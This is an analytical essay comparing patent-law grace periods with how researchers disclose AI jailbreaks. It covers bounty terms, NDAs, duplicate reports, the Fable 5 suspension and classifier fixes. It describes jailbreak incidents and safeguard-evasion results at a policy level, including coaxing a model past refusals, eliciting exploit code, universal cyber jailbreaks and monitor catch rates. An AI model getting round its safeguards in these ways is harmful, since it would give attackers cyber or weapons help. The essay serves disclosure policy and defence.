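This makes it hard to predict what a worldwide grace period would do. The EPO's *The economic effects of introducing a grace period in Europe* (2015), a report on a workshop of more than 60 patent experts, notes that global companies use existing grace periods only as a safety net after accidental disclosures. If Europe and China adopted the rule, these companies could start deliberately publishing before filing, and both the benefits and the uncertainty might be much larger than current figures suggest. When the chair of one session asked who wanted Europe to introduce a grace period alone, without concessions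 from other countries, nobody did. Some academics preferred no grace period at all, because "if you publish, you lose" is easier to teach researchers than a list of deadlines and exceptions.

AI developers' policies could create the same problem as national patent laws. Fire and Rokach's jailbreak affected several leading models. If one developer promised not to penalize early publication and another threatened to close the accounts of anyone who published early, a researcher who needed access to both would have to follow the stricter policy.

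## What does a researcher lose by publishing an AI weakness early, and to whom?

A researcher who posts a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it may lose a bounty, official credit for the discovery, or the account used to make it. If the researcher has signed a non-disclosure agreement, the post breaks a contract. The developer may also sue. Losing the bounty or the credit is rather like losing a patent. The other losses come from the developer's control over its own product and contracts, and the patent rule has no counterpart for them:

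| What the finder may lose | Why | Who causes the loss | Nearest counterpart in patent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bounty | The finder published before the fix | The developer | Strict novelty |
| The bounty or official credit | Someone else reported the weakness first | Another finder | A rival's application |
| A journal article | Someone else published the same result first | Another researcher | A rival's publication |
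| The account | The testing broke the developer's usage policy | The developer | None |
| Freedom to speak | The finder signed a non-disclosure agreement | The developer | None |
| Time and money in court | The developer objects to the testing or the publication | The developer | None |

Only the other finder and the other researcher resemble someone who files a later patent application. The developer is more like the patent office, since it decides who came first and whether a report qualifies. Unlike a patent office, though, the developer pays for reports and sells a product that looks worse each time it accepts one.

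### Most jailbreaks earn no bounty

Researchers often have no bounty to lose. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks that people carry out in their own sessions, and it excluded jailbreaks again when it opened a separate bounty program for AI flaws two years later, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google wants people to report harmful content through the feedback buttons in its products, which record the model version and the user's context.

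Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but can't describe the method that produced it. Google sends no acknowledgement, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak this way has no dated receipt to show if someone else later claims to have found it first.

Meta accepts reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave list it among the companies that exclude jailbreaks, along with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In a notice to researchers that ran until June 2026, xAI offered $250 to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws and directed people with jailbreaks to an email address. Barton-Cooper had received an automated reply from that address in October 2025, and apparently had no bounty to lose by publishing. Publishing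 might have led to a ban or a lawsuit, but a rule that restored lost rewards would not have helped.

OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty program for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks a customer's AI agent, but it handles jailbreaks in occasional private campaigns. Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks.

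That address slightly weakens Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the private programs has nowhere to report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. But an address helps little if nobody answers, as the xAI case shows. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks sent by email.

A finder can sometimes get paid by someone other than the model's developer. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the price list of a bounty program independent of the big developers, lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

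### Money or the freedom to publish

The large rewards are for universal jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biological safety questions from a clean chat. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program permanent, with rolling applications. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticized bounties that run for only a month or two. OpenAI's program already met part of what they asked for, but it covers only biology.

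Anthropic's program is also open only to people it has accepted. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks". Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for jailbreaks that defeated a new safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and moved participants to a successor program that May.

Anthropic forbids participants from telling outsiders about jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications. Unlike a waiting period, these restrictions don't end when the weakness is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that participants can't be sure they're allowed to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

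A researcher who signs such an agreement to join the program gives up the freedom to publish. Someone who doesn't join can still post a jailbreak, but loses the chance of $50,000. A grace period that protected publication would therefore do little for participants unless it also overrode their contracts.

Anthropic treats jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks differently. It opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for companies, for reporting such jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use the channel without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. But the channel pays nothing, so Anthropic offers a finder either money or the freedom to publish, depending on what the jailbreak is for.

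Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference more to outside pressure than to the size of the danger. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government had reportedly suspended access to it over its cyber capabilities, and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle reports. If they are right, developers could offer similar terms for other jailbreaks but have had less reason to. A developer could reply that a published recipe for a pathogen is harder to recover from than a published cyberattack. That may justify more secrecy about the recipe, but it hardly justifies permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works.

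### Publishing before the fix

Under the strict novelty rule in European patent law, an inventor's own publication defeats a later claim. The clearest similar bounty rule is in Google's general program, which covers ordinary security flaws but not jailbreaks. Google asks finders for reasonable advance notice before they publish, and those who don't give it usually get no reward, although the company decides case by case. Selling the flaw to a broker usually has the same effect.

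Google's condition also lasts longer than strict novelty does. A European inventor loses nothing by publishing a few hours after filing for a patent, but a finder who publishes that soon after reporting a flaw to Google will usually lose the reward, because Google has had no time to fix it. Anthropic's public policy asks finders not to mention even the existence of a flaw until the company confirms in writing that they may. The patent grace period excuses only publication before filing, so a version that helped these finders would also have to excuse publication after the report.

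The rules are less clear for weapons-related jailbreaks. OpenAI's July announcement contains no rule about jailbreaks that an applicant has already posted. Anthropic's 2024 offer was for "novel" attacks, which could mean new to Anthropic or new to the world. Under the first reading, a finder who posted an attack and reported it an hour later might still have qualified, provided nobody at the company had seen the post. Under the second, posting first would have disqualified the finder, as it does under strict novelty in patent law.

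Since May 2025 Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public platforms, if the jailbreaks elicit information about biological threats. The announcement doesn't mention a reward for these reports, but someone who has only read a post can now report the jailbreak before the person who posted it does. Patent law would stop a reader from patenting an invention described in the inventor's article.

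Even a researcher who follows every rule can't count on being paid. A patent applicant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to a patent, but Google calls its bounty program experimental and discretionary and can cancel it at any time. xAI's terms limit what a participant can recover from the company to $200. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention complaints from Hacker News readers that people who signed OpenAI's agreement have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. A researcher who publishes early therefore loses a chance of a bounty, which may be small.

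### Duplicate reports

Another finder can also take the reward by reporting first. Anthropic's security bounty pays only for the first report of a flaw, and only if its staff can reproduce it. xAI's terms are similar. Google also favors the first reporter, summarizing its rule as "First in, best dressed". HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* reserve public recognition for the first person who files a valid report and follows the platform's publication rules.

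Suppose Alice finds a flaw in a Google product that the company's bounty covers, and publishes it on 1 March without reporting it. Bob, who found the same flaw independently, reports it on 2 March. Google rewards the first person to alert it to a flaw it didn't know about. Bob may get the money if nobody at Google has seen Alice's post. If someone has, Google already knows about the flaw, and Bob may get nothing either.

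In patent law, Alice's article would bar Bob from a valid patent even if the examiner overlooked it, and a competitor could use it to challenge his patent years later. Bounty programs have no comparable procedure, so Alice would have to persuade Google herself, probably after it had paid Bob.

Bob can also lose to an earlier report he couldn't have seen. If Carol privately reported the flaw in February, Google owes Bob nothing, much as an inventor can lose to a rival's application that is still secret. The inventor can usually check later, because the patent office eventually publishes most applications, but Bob may have to trust Google that Carol reported first.

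The company's own unpublished work can have the same effect. In May 2026 Anthropic was repairing the part of Claude Code, its programming agent, that asks users for permission before running a command. It warned that it would probably close new reports of ways to bypass this step as duplicates if the repair would also fix them. This is reasonable, since there is little benefit in paying for reports of problems that are about to be fixed, but it means an outsider can't tell beforehand whether a week's work will earn anything.

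A researcher who reports a flaw that someone else has already reported may get no money or recognition and still have to wait to publish. Under HackerOne's default setting, a report that the company has resolved becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects. For a duplicate report, both sides have to agree. If 180 days pass without a response from the company, the researcher may publish, unless the program's policy forbids it. A researcher who suspects that others have found the same flaw therefore has some reason to publish it without reporting it first.

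### Why the private report wins

A security researcher secures a reward by telling the developer about a weakness in private, and risks losing it by telling the public. Patent law differs in that an inventor who tells one person in private gets no protection against rivals, as Liao learned in *Sanho v. Kaijet*.

Patents and bounties treat early publication differently because they reward different things. Inventors receive patents in exchange for informing the public, so an inventor who publishes early has already done part of what the patent requires. Developers pay bounties to learn about a problem while they can still fix it privately. A researcher who posts a jailbreak publicly gives the developer that information for free and removes the chance of a private fix.

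Developers would therefore be harder to persuade than patent offices to accept a grace period. They would be paying for something that they and attackers could already read online. The best reply is that a post seldom contains everything a developer needs. Google pays one and a half times the usual reward for a report that explains the root cause of a flaw and proposes a fix. A researcher who publishes early could still supply that analysis afterwards, and a developer might pay something for it, though probably less than for a full report with advance notice.

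One of the four scores in Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks measures how easily an attacker can obtain the method. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, and one that is already public scores the maximum, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. That is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, and it doesn't affect payments because the cyber channel is unpaid. But if a developer tied bounties to such a scale, a grace period would let finders raise their own rewards by publishing first. To prevent this, the developer would have to score the jailbreak as it stood before publication.

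### Credit, and journals that accept the second paper

Publishing early usually helps a finder get credit from other researchers. A dated post shows who found the weakness and when, whatever a bounty platform decides. A finder who waits is more likely to lose the credit, because another team may scoop them by publishing first. Journals have traditionally rejected the second paper on a result as redundant.

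PLOS, a non-profit publisher of scientific journals, has a rule resembling a grace period that protects researchers whose competitors publish first. Under its *Complementary Research* policy, editors judging whether a paper is new enough ignore competing articles and preprints that appeared after the paper was submitted or in the six months before. The researchers have to cite the competing work and discuss it. *PLOS Biology* introduced the policy in 2018, and PLOS extended it to all its journals in 2020, according to PLOS's *Making strides in research reporting* (2021). PLOS also defends the policy on the scientific grounds that two independent studies with the same result are better evidence than one.

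Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak on 1 March and agrees to wait 90 days. Another team publishes the same jailbreak on 1 April. The researcher's waiting period ends on 30 May, and a PLOS journal would disregard the other team's paper until 1 October, so the researcher would have four months after the wait to finish the article.

Unlike the American patent rule, which protects whoever disclosed first, the PLOS policy protects whoever came second, even if they had disclosed nothing. The policy would therefore help finders who keep quiet more than those who disclose early. It does reward early disclosure in one way, by letting the journal extend the protection beyond six months if the researchers had posted a preprint of the same manuscript. This extension is the closest thing to a working grace period outside patent law, though the editors decide whether to grant it.

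PLOS can be generous because a journal can publish both papers, whereas two rival inventors can't each have the exclusive right to the same valve. A bounty falls between these cases, since a developer could pay both finders or split the money. But paying every duplicate report in full would be expensive and would encourage people to share a jailbreak with friends so that each could report it. PLOS's policy also covers only its own journals, while AI researchers publish mostly at conferences and on preprint servers.

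### Accounts and lawsuits

A developer can close the account of someone who tests its model. Google warns that it can't guarantee it will restore an account it has disabled because of testing, and recommends testing from a separate one. Meta promises not to sue researchers who comply with its bounty terms or report them to the police, but it decides at its sole discretion who has complied. Its ordinary terms of use still apply.

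A ban of this kind punishes the testing. The developer may learn of the testing through publication, but a private report also reveals it, often with screenshots from the finder's own account. A rule that excused only early publication would still let the developer close the account over the prompts used in testing. This problem rarely arises in patent law, because an engineer doesn't need a rival's permission to design a valve.

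The same is true of many possible lawsuits, which would concern how the finder used the model. A company can also threaten to sue over the publication itself, and at least one has done so, citing its patents.

### Patents as a threat to finders

In February 2007, IOActive, a Seattle security company, planned to show at the Black Hat conference in Washington how to copy the access cards that open many office doors. Before the talk, HID Global, which made the cards, sent IOActive a letter demanding that it publish nothing at the conference or in any other public forum, and warning that the talk would "subject you to further liability" (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2007). *BlackHat Presenters Threatened with Patent Suit for Exposing RFID Vulnerabilities* (Ozer, 2007) described this as a threat to sue for patent infringement. Ozer worked for the American Civil Liberties Union and was due to speak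 after the IOActive talk.

HID denied threatening anyone. In Help Net Security's *HID Global statement on IOActive withdrawing their Black Hat presentation* (2007), the company said it had only informed IOActive of its patents. That claim is hard to reconcile with the demand in the letter.

Granick (2007), in *Patently Bad Move Gags Critics*, called the patent claim "both colorable and totally weak". It was colorable, meaning arguable in court, because a homemade card reader might infringe a broadly worded patent on card readers. It was weak because American patent law forbids making, using or selling an invention without permission, but not describing it.

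IOActive withdrew the talk even though the claim against it was weak. Later that year its research director gave a shorter version without circuit diagrams, source code or the names of particular vendors. *RFID for Beginners++* (Paget, 2007), the slides for that version, put the cost of a defense at $10 million in patent lawyers' time, probably not a careful estimate, and said the company couldn't risk it.

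A grace period would not have helped IOActive, which wasn't trying to patent anything. HID would have objected just the same if the talk had taken place a year later. HID made the flawed product, so its position was like that of an AI developer. It already had its patents and had no interest in claiming the discovery.

A few months later another firm, Intellectual Weapons, did propose to act as a later filer. It planned to wait until someone discovered a security flaw, patent the fix, and then charge the vendor for repairing its own product. Maebe (2007), in *Company Aims To Patent Security Patches*, reported that the firm would consider only flaws in well-known products from wealthy makers. Webster (2007), in *Firm offers to patent security fixes*, noted that bounty schemes at the time seldom paid more than about $10,000, which may explain why anyone thought patents could be more profitable.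 Both are brief notices of a plan, so they are not evidence that it worked.

A researcher who publishes a weakness together with a fix stops anyone else from patenting that fix, but could still patent it under the ordinary American grace period. If the researcher publishes only the weakness, someone else may still be able to patent a fix, unless it would be obvious to a skilled person who had read about the weakness.

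## How does a weakness in a model differ from an invention?

Publishing a jailbreak too early can hurt strangers, while publishing a valve design too early mostly hurts the engineer's own chance of a patent. Attackers can use the jailbreak until the developer has a fix, and a lasting fix may not exist. The person who found the jailbreak can't repair the model, because it belongs to someone else. Jailbreaks are also harder to compare than valves, which a patent examiner can compare part by part. A jailbreak works only some of the time, comes in many variants, and may be dangerous this year and trivial the next.

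The biggest problem with the analogy is that publishing a weakness can endanger strangers. Patent law can be generous to people who publish early only as long as publishing is safe.

### Who bears the risk

When an engineer publishes a valve design early, the main harm is that competitors stay uncertain for longer. An early description of a jailbreak can help customers and other developers, but attackers may also use it as instructions.

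The standard answer to this worry in ordinary software security is that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic cites this long-held view among security experts when explaining why it lets its models find some software flaws. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks. A company that reads about a flaw in its web server can often switch off the affected feature while it waits for a patch. A customer who reads about a jailbreak can't change the model's safeguards, and neither can a hospital that an attacker targets with the model's help. Only the developer can, and a private email would inform the developer just as well as publication. The case for publication is stronger when the developer ignores the email, as xAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's.

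A grace period lets inventors keep patent rights they would otherwise lose by publishing, but one for jailbreaks could also encourage publications that harm people. Its protection would therefore have to depend on what the researcher published. American patent law makes no exception for dangerous articles, and it protects inventors better the more detail they publish.

The reward would also have to be different. A patent lets the engineer stop other people from making the valve. No government would give a finder the exclusive right to use a jailbreak, and few finders would want it. They want money, credit or freedom from punishment, and they usually have to get these from the company they have just embarrassed, which may deny that they found anything.

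### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 a disagreement of this kind took a leading AI model offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a small group of trusted partners because it is so good at hacking. To make Fable 5 safe for everyone else, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers without producing anything dangerous.

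Shortly after the release, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots as evidence. The answers covered subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but the classifiers operate separately. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless concluded that users had got around the ban on cyberattacks.

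Amazon's researchers reported a different finding in private, with much larger consequences. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

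The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

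Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak". Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a weakness like this, companies could hardly release new models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, agreed that the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own systems.

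A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The person said the government would not have intervened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An administration official said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with officials.

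The jailbreak may not fully explain the reaction, because Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's account may also be biased, because the company wanted its product back.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* also reported.

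OpenAI had a different experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public on 9 July. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in the model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research from disclose.io, called this arguably worse than Amazon's finding. The US government had limited the model to selected partners for about two weeks, but it cleared the wider release and did not withdraw the model when OpenAI disclosed the jailbreaks. One difference is that OpenAI had invited the testing and already worked on fixes. Even so, the severity of a jailbreak seems to be a poor guide to what happens after someone reports it.

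Amazon's private report led to a shutdown, a more serious result than the argument that Pliny's public post caused. Patent law's distinction between public and private disclosure therefore doesn't separate harmless disclosures of AI weaknesses from harmful ones. A rule that covered only publication wouldn't apply to someone who reports a weakness to the government, although that may be what a developer fears most.

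### What developers can fix, and how fast

An inventor can publish the design of a valve without waiting for anyone to repair it. But under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a jailbreak delays publishing it, on the assumption that the developer can do something useful in the meantime.

Adding or retraining a classifier is probably the fastest remedy, since the model doesn't have to change. Anthropic had a new classifier within 18 days of the directive and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and the classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead.

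OpenAI has published more detailed measurements for the GPT-5.6 models. In Sol, one set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity for signs of an upcoming harmful answer. The system can pause the answer for a second check, which may block it. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material.

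OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best one from this search, so the jailbreak barely impaired its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks. The rate fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. A developer that knows exactly which attack it faces can apparently fix that particular weakness.

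Developers can also train the model itself to refuse. This training may take longer to reach users because it often comes with a new model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but Astra is a different and more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

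Training can also make refusals slightly worse. On one set of severe biology requests, 94.3% of Sol's answers were not unsafe, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Over the same period, the share of harmless biology requests handled without an unnecessary refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to catch old problems that return (*Safety overview*, 2026).

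A third option is to act against the user. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, restrict what it may ask, or ban it, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. These measures can slow an attacker who needs many attempts, but they leave the jailbreak open to everyone else. They may also catch researchers, whose repeated attempts to get past a safeguard look much like an attacker's. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool and offers vetted defenders a separate form of access.

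### Can a developer fix the weakness or only the example?

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen a few examples.

The 2024 paper *Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with Few Examples* supports the idea behind their reply. It proposed that developers respond quickly to each new attack instead of seeking perfect resistance. The researchers built a benchmark that gives a defense a few examples of a jailbreaking strategy, lets it adapt, and then measures how well it resists, and they used it to test five ways of adapting. But they chose this approach because no existing defense was invulnerable, which is rather close to Google's point.

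The UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 help show where each side is right. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the institute tested again, finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. By the release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. An outsider would probably need longer, because the institute's testers had more help than a real attacker would, including access to the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged.

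Barton-Cooper and Gleave seem to be right that a developer can block a known technique quickly, and Google seems to be right that this doesn't solve the underlying problem. Companies could still accept reports, just as software vendors pay for reports of flaws even though new ones keep appearing after each patch.

Safeguards are nevertheless getting harder to break, at least in some models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost a low-effort attacker $58 for the weakest model and more than $14,000 for the strongest models, if they have one at all.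 Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known type with known defenses. Some developers are therefore leaving weaknesses in place that others have learned to fix, and a long delay before publication does little good if the developer isn't using the time to work on a fix.

An outsider may not be able to tell whether a fix works. The UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. An independent researcher with an ordinary account has less access than a government institute, and will often have to trust the developer.

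Fixes can also change later. Developers keep adjusting their classifiers, so a jailbreak that fails in July could in principle work again in October. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company adjusted its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests than at launch, though nothing suggests that this reopened an old jailbreak.

A rule that allows publication "after the fix" would have to define a fix. It could count a weakness as fixed once the reported technique fails in nearly all attempts. The developer can achieve that, and a third party with access to the model can test it. If the rule required that no similar technique work, the finder might never be allowed to publish.

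### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because the model ran on servers that it and its partners controlled. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. The developer can release a better version, but it can't delete the downloaded copies or force anyone to update.

Developers can't apply the usual fixes to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A person running the model at home can leave out the classifiers, has no account for the developer to suspend, and can keep using the old weights after the developer retrains the model. Companies that offer the model as an online service can still add protections, so a private report to them may help their customers, but it won't stop an attacker who already has the file.

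For an open-weight model, waiting for a fix can't protect anyone from people who use the original weights. Waiting might still give the developer time to improve the next version, or give governments and likely victims time to prepare. But publication may add less danger than it would for a closed model, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing instead of using a jailbreak. The finder would have to judge how much the published method adds to what retraining already makes possible.

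### When are two jailbreaks the same?

Patent examiners compare an earlier document with an application element by element, and even they need elaborate rules for comparing a metal valve with a copper one. Jailbreaks are harder to compare, partly because language models don't always answer the same prompt in the same way.

Suppose Alice reports a jailbreak that works one time in ten. If the developer tries it five times, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails every time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The developer would need 29 attempts for at least a 95% chance of seeing it work. Anthropic's security bounty pays only for flaws its staff can reproduce. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, Alice could lose the reward because the tester gave up too soon. The developer might also have changed a classifier since she sent the report, so that a jailbreak that worked for her no longer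 works for the tester.

Suppose Bob rewords Alice's jailbreak so that it works nine times in ten and also succeeds on two other companies' models. Under patent rules, his version might count as a separate improvement. The original model's developer may see the same weakness with better wording, but the other two companies knew of no weakness to fix before Bob's version.

One practical test would be whether the same fix stops both versions of a jailbreak. Anthropic planned to handle duplicate reports about Claude Code in a similar way. The test fits the purpose of a bounty, since the developer pays to learn what it needs to fix. But the developer can apply the test only after building the fix, and a broad enough classifier could make almost every later report a duplicate. Two developers with different safeguards could also reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of jailbreaks.

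The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed a system closer to patent examination. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would also judge the severity and authorize public disclosure. Alice and Bob would get a neutral decision on what each had found, but a government agency would also have a say over when they could publish. No patent office has that power over an ordinary journal article about a valve.

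### Severity depends on the date

Companies and governments had no common scale for jailbreaks when Amazon made its report. Anthropic has since drafted one for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

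| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
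| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another unfixed weakness.

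Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have received a more severe rating for giving attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. A jailbreak that lets a model do the same thing today is rated zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

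Capability gain resembles the novelty requirement in patent law, since both compare a finding with what was already available. But patent law makes the comparison as of a fixed date, normally the filing date. If an engineer files a patent on a valve and everyone in the industry learns about it a year later, the patent is unaffected. A jailbreak's severity, however, can fall every time a competitor releases a better model.

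On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low for capability gain, perhaps zero, because weaker models could do the same work. A low score might not have reassured the administration, because the scale measures what a jailbreak has already made possible, while the official who spoke to Axios seemed more concerned about what Mythos could do if more of its safeguards were bypassed. A minor jailbreak of a very capable model may deserve attention even if it hasn't yet produced anything dangerous, but it is hard to say how much, since every model has minor weaknesses.

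Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft scale, but they point out that developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves and have a reason to grade them low, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Anthropic also drafted the scale just after it lost access to its own market over a finding it considered minor. OpenAI says it is also working with others in the industry on a common rating system, which would at least make one company's unusually low grades easier to notice.

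If bounties depended on such ratings, a year-long grace period would need a fixed date for the assessment. Suppose a researcher posts a serious jailbreak in June and claims a bounty the following May. By then, several models might be able to do without a jailbreak what only the jailbroken model could do in June, so the jailbreak could be rated zero. To rate it as of just before publication, the developer would have to reconstruct what its own model and everyone else's could do eleven months earlier.

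## How long do finders wait for a fix before they publish?

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually give the vendor 45 to 90 days, and the wait is getting shorter. Anthropic, which now finds thousands of flaws in other people's software, will cut its standard wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports from January 2027 onward.

AI weaknesses have no common deadline. Transluce generally gives developers 60 days. Participants in the private bounty programs may have to stay silent forever.

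A finder who agrees to wait risks someone else finding and publishing the same weakness first, and a patent-style rule might have to cover that risk.

### From secrecy to deadlines

CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of security flaws since 1988. In its early years it passed them to the vendor and published nothing until a fix was ready. Critics complained that vendors with no deadline left flaws unfixed for months or years. Some of these critics began to publish everything as soon as they found it, a practice called full disclosure. They often used Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993.

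Supporters of full disclosure argued that embarrassed vendors work faster and that system administrators can protect themselves only against flaws they know about. Opponents replied that attackers also read the mailing lists where flaws are published. In the 2001 essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed researchers who published working attack code for helping people write worms such as Code Red and Nimda.

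CERT/CC adopted a compromise in October 2000. It would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as flaws already under attack or flaws that required a change to a technical standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave admire this arrangement because no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

Google's Project Zero set its 90-day deadline in 2014 and at first enforced it to the day. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The following month Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension, and in 2021 it added the 30 days for users to install a patch.

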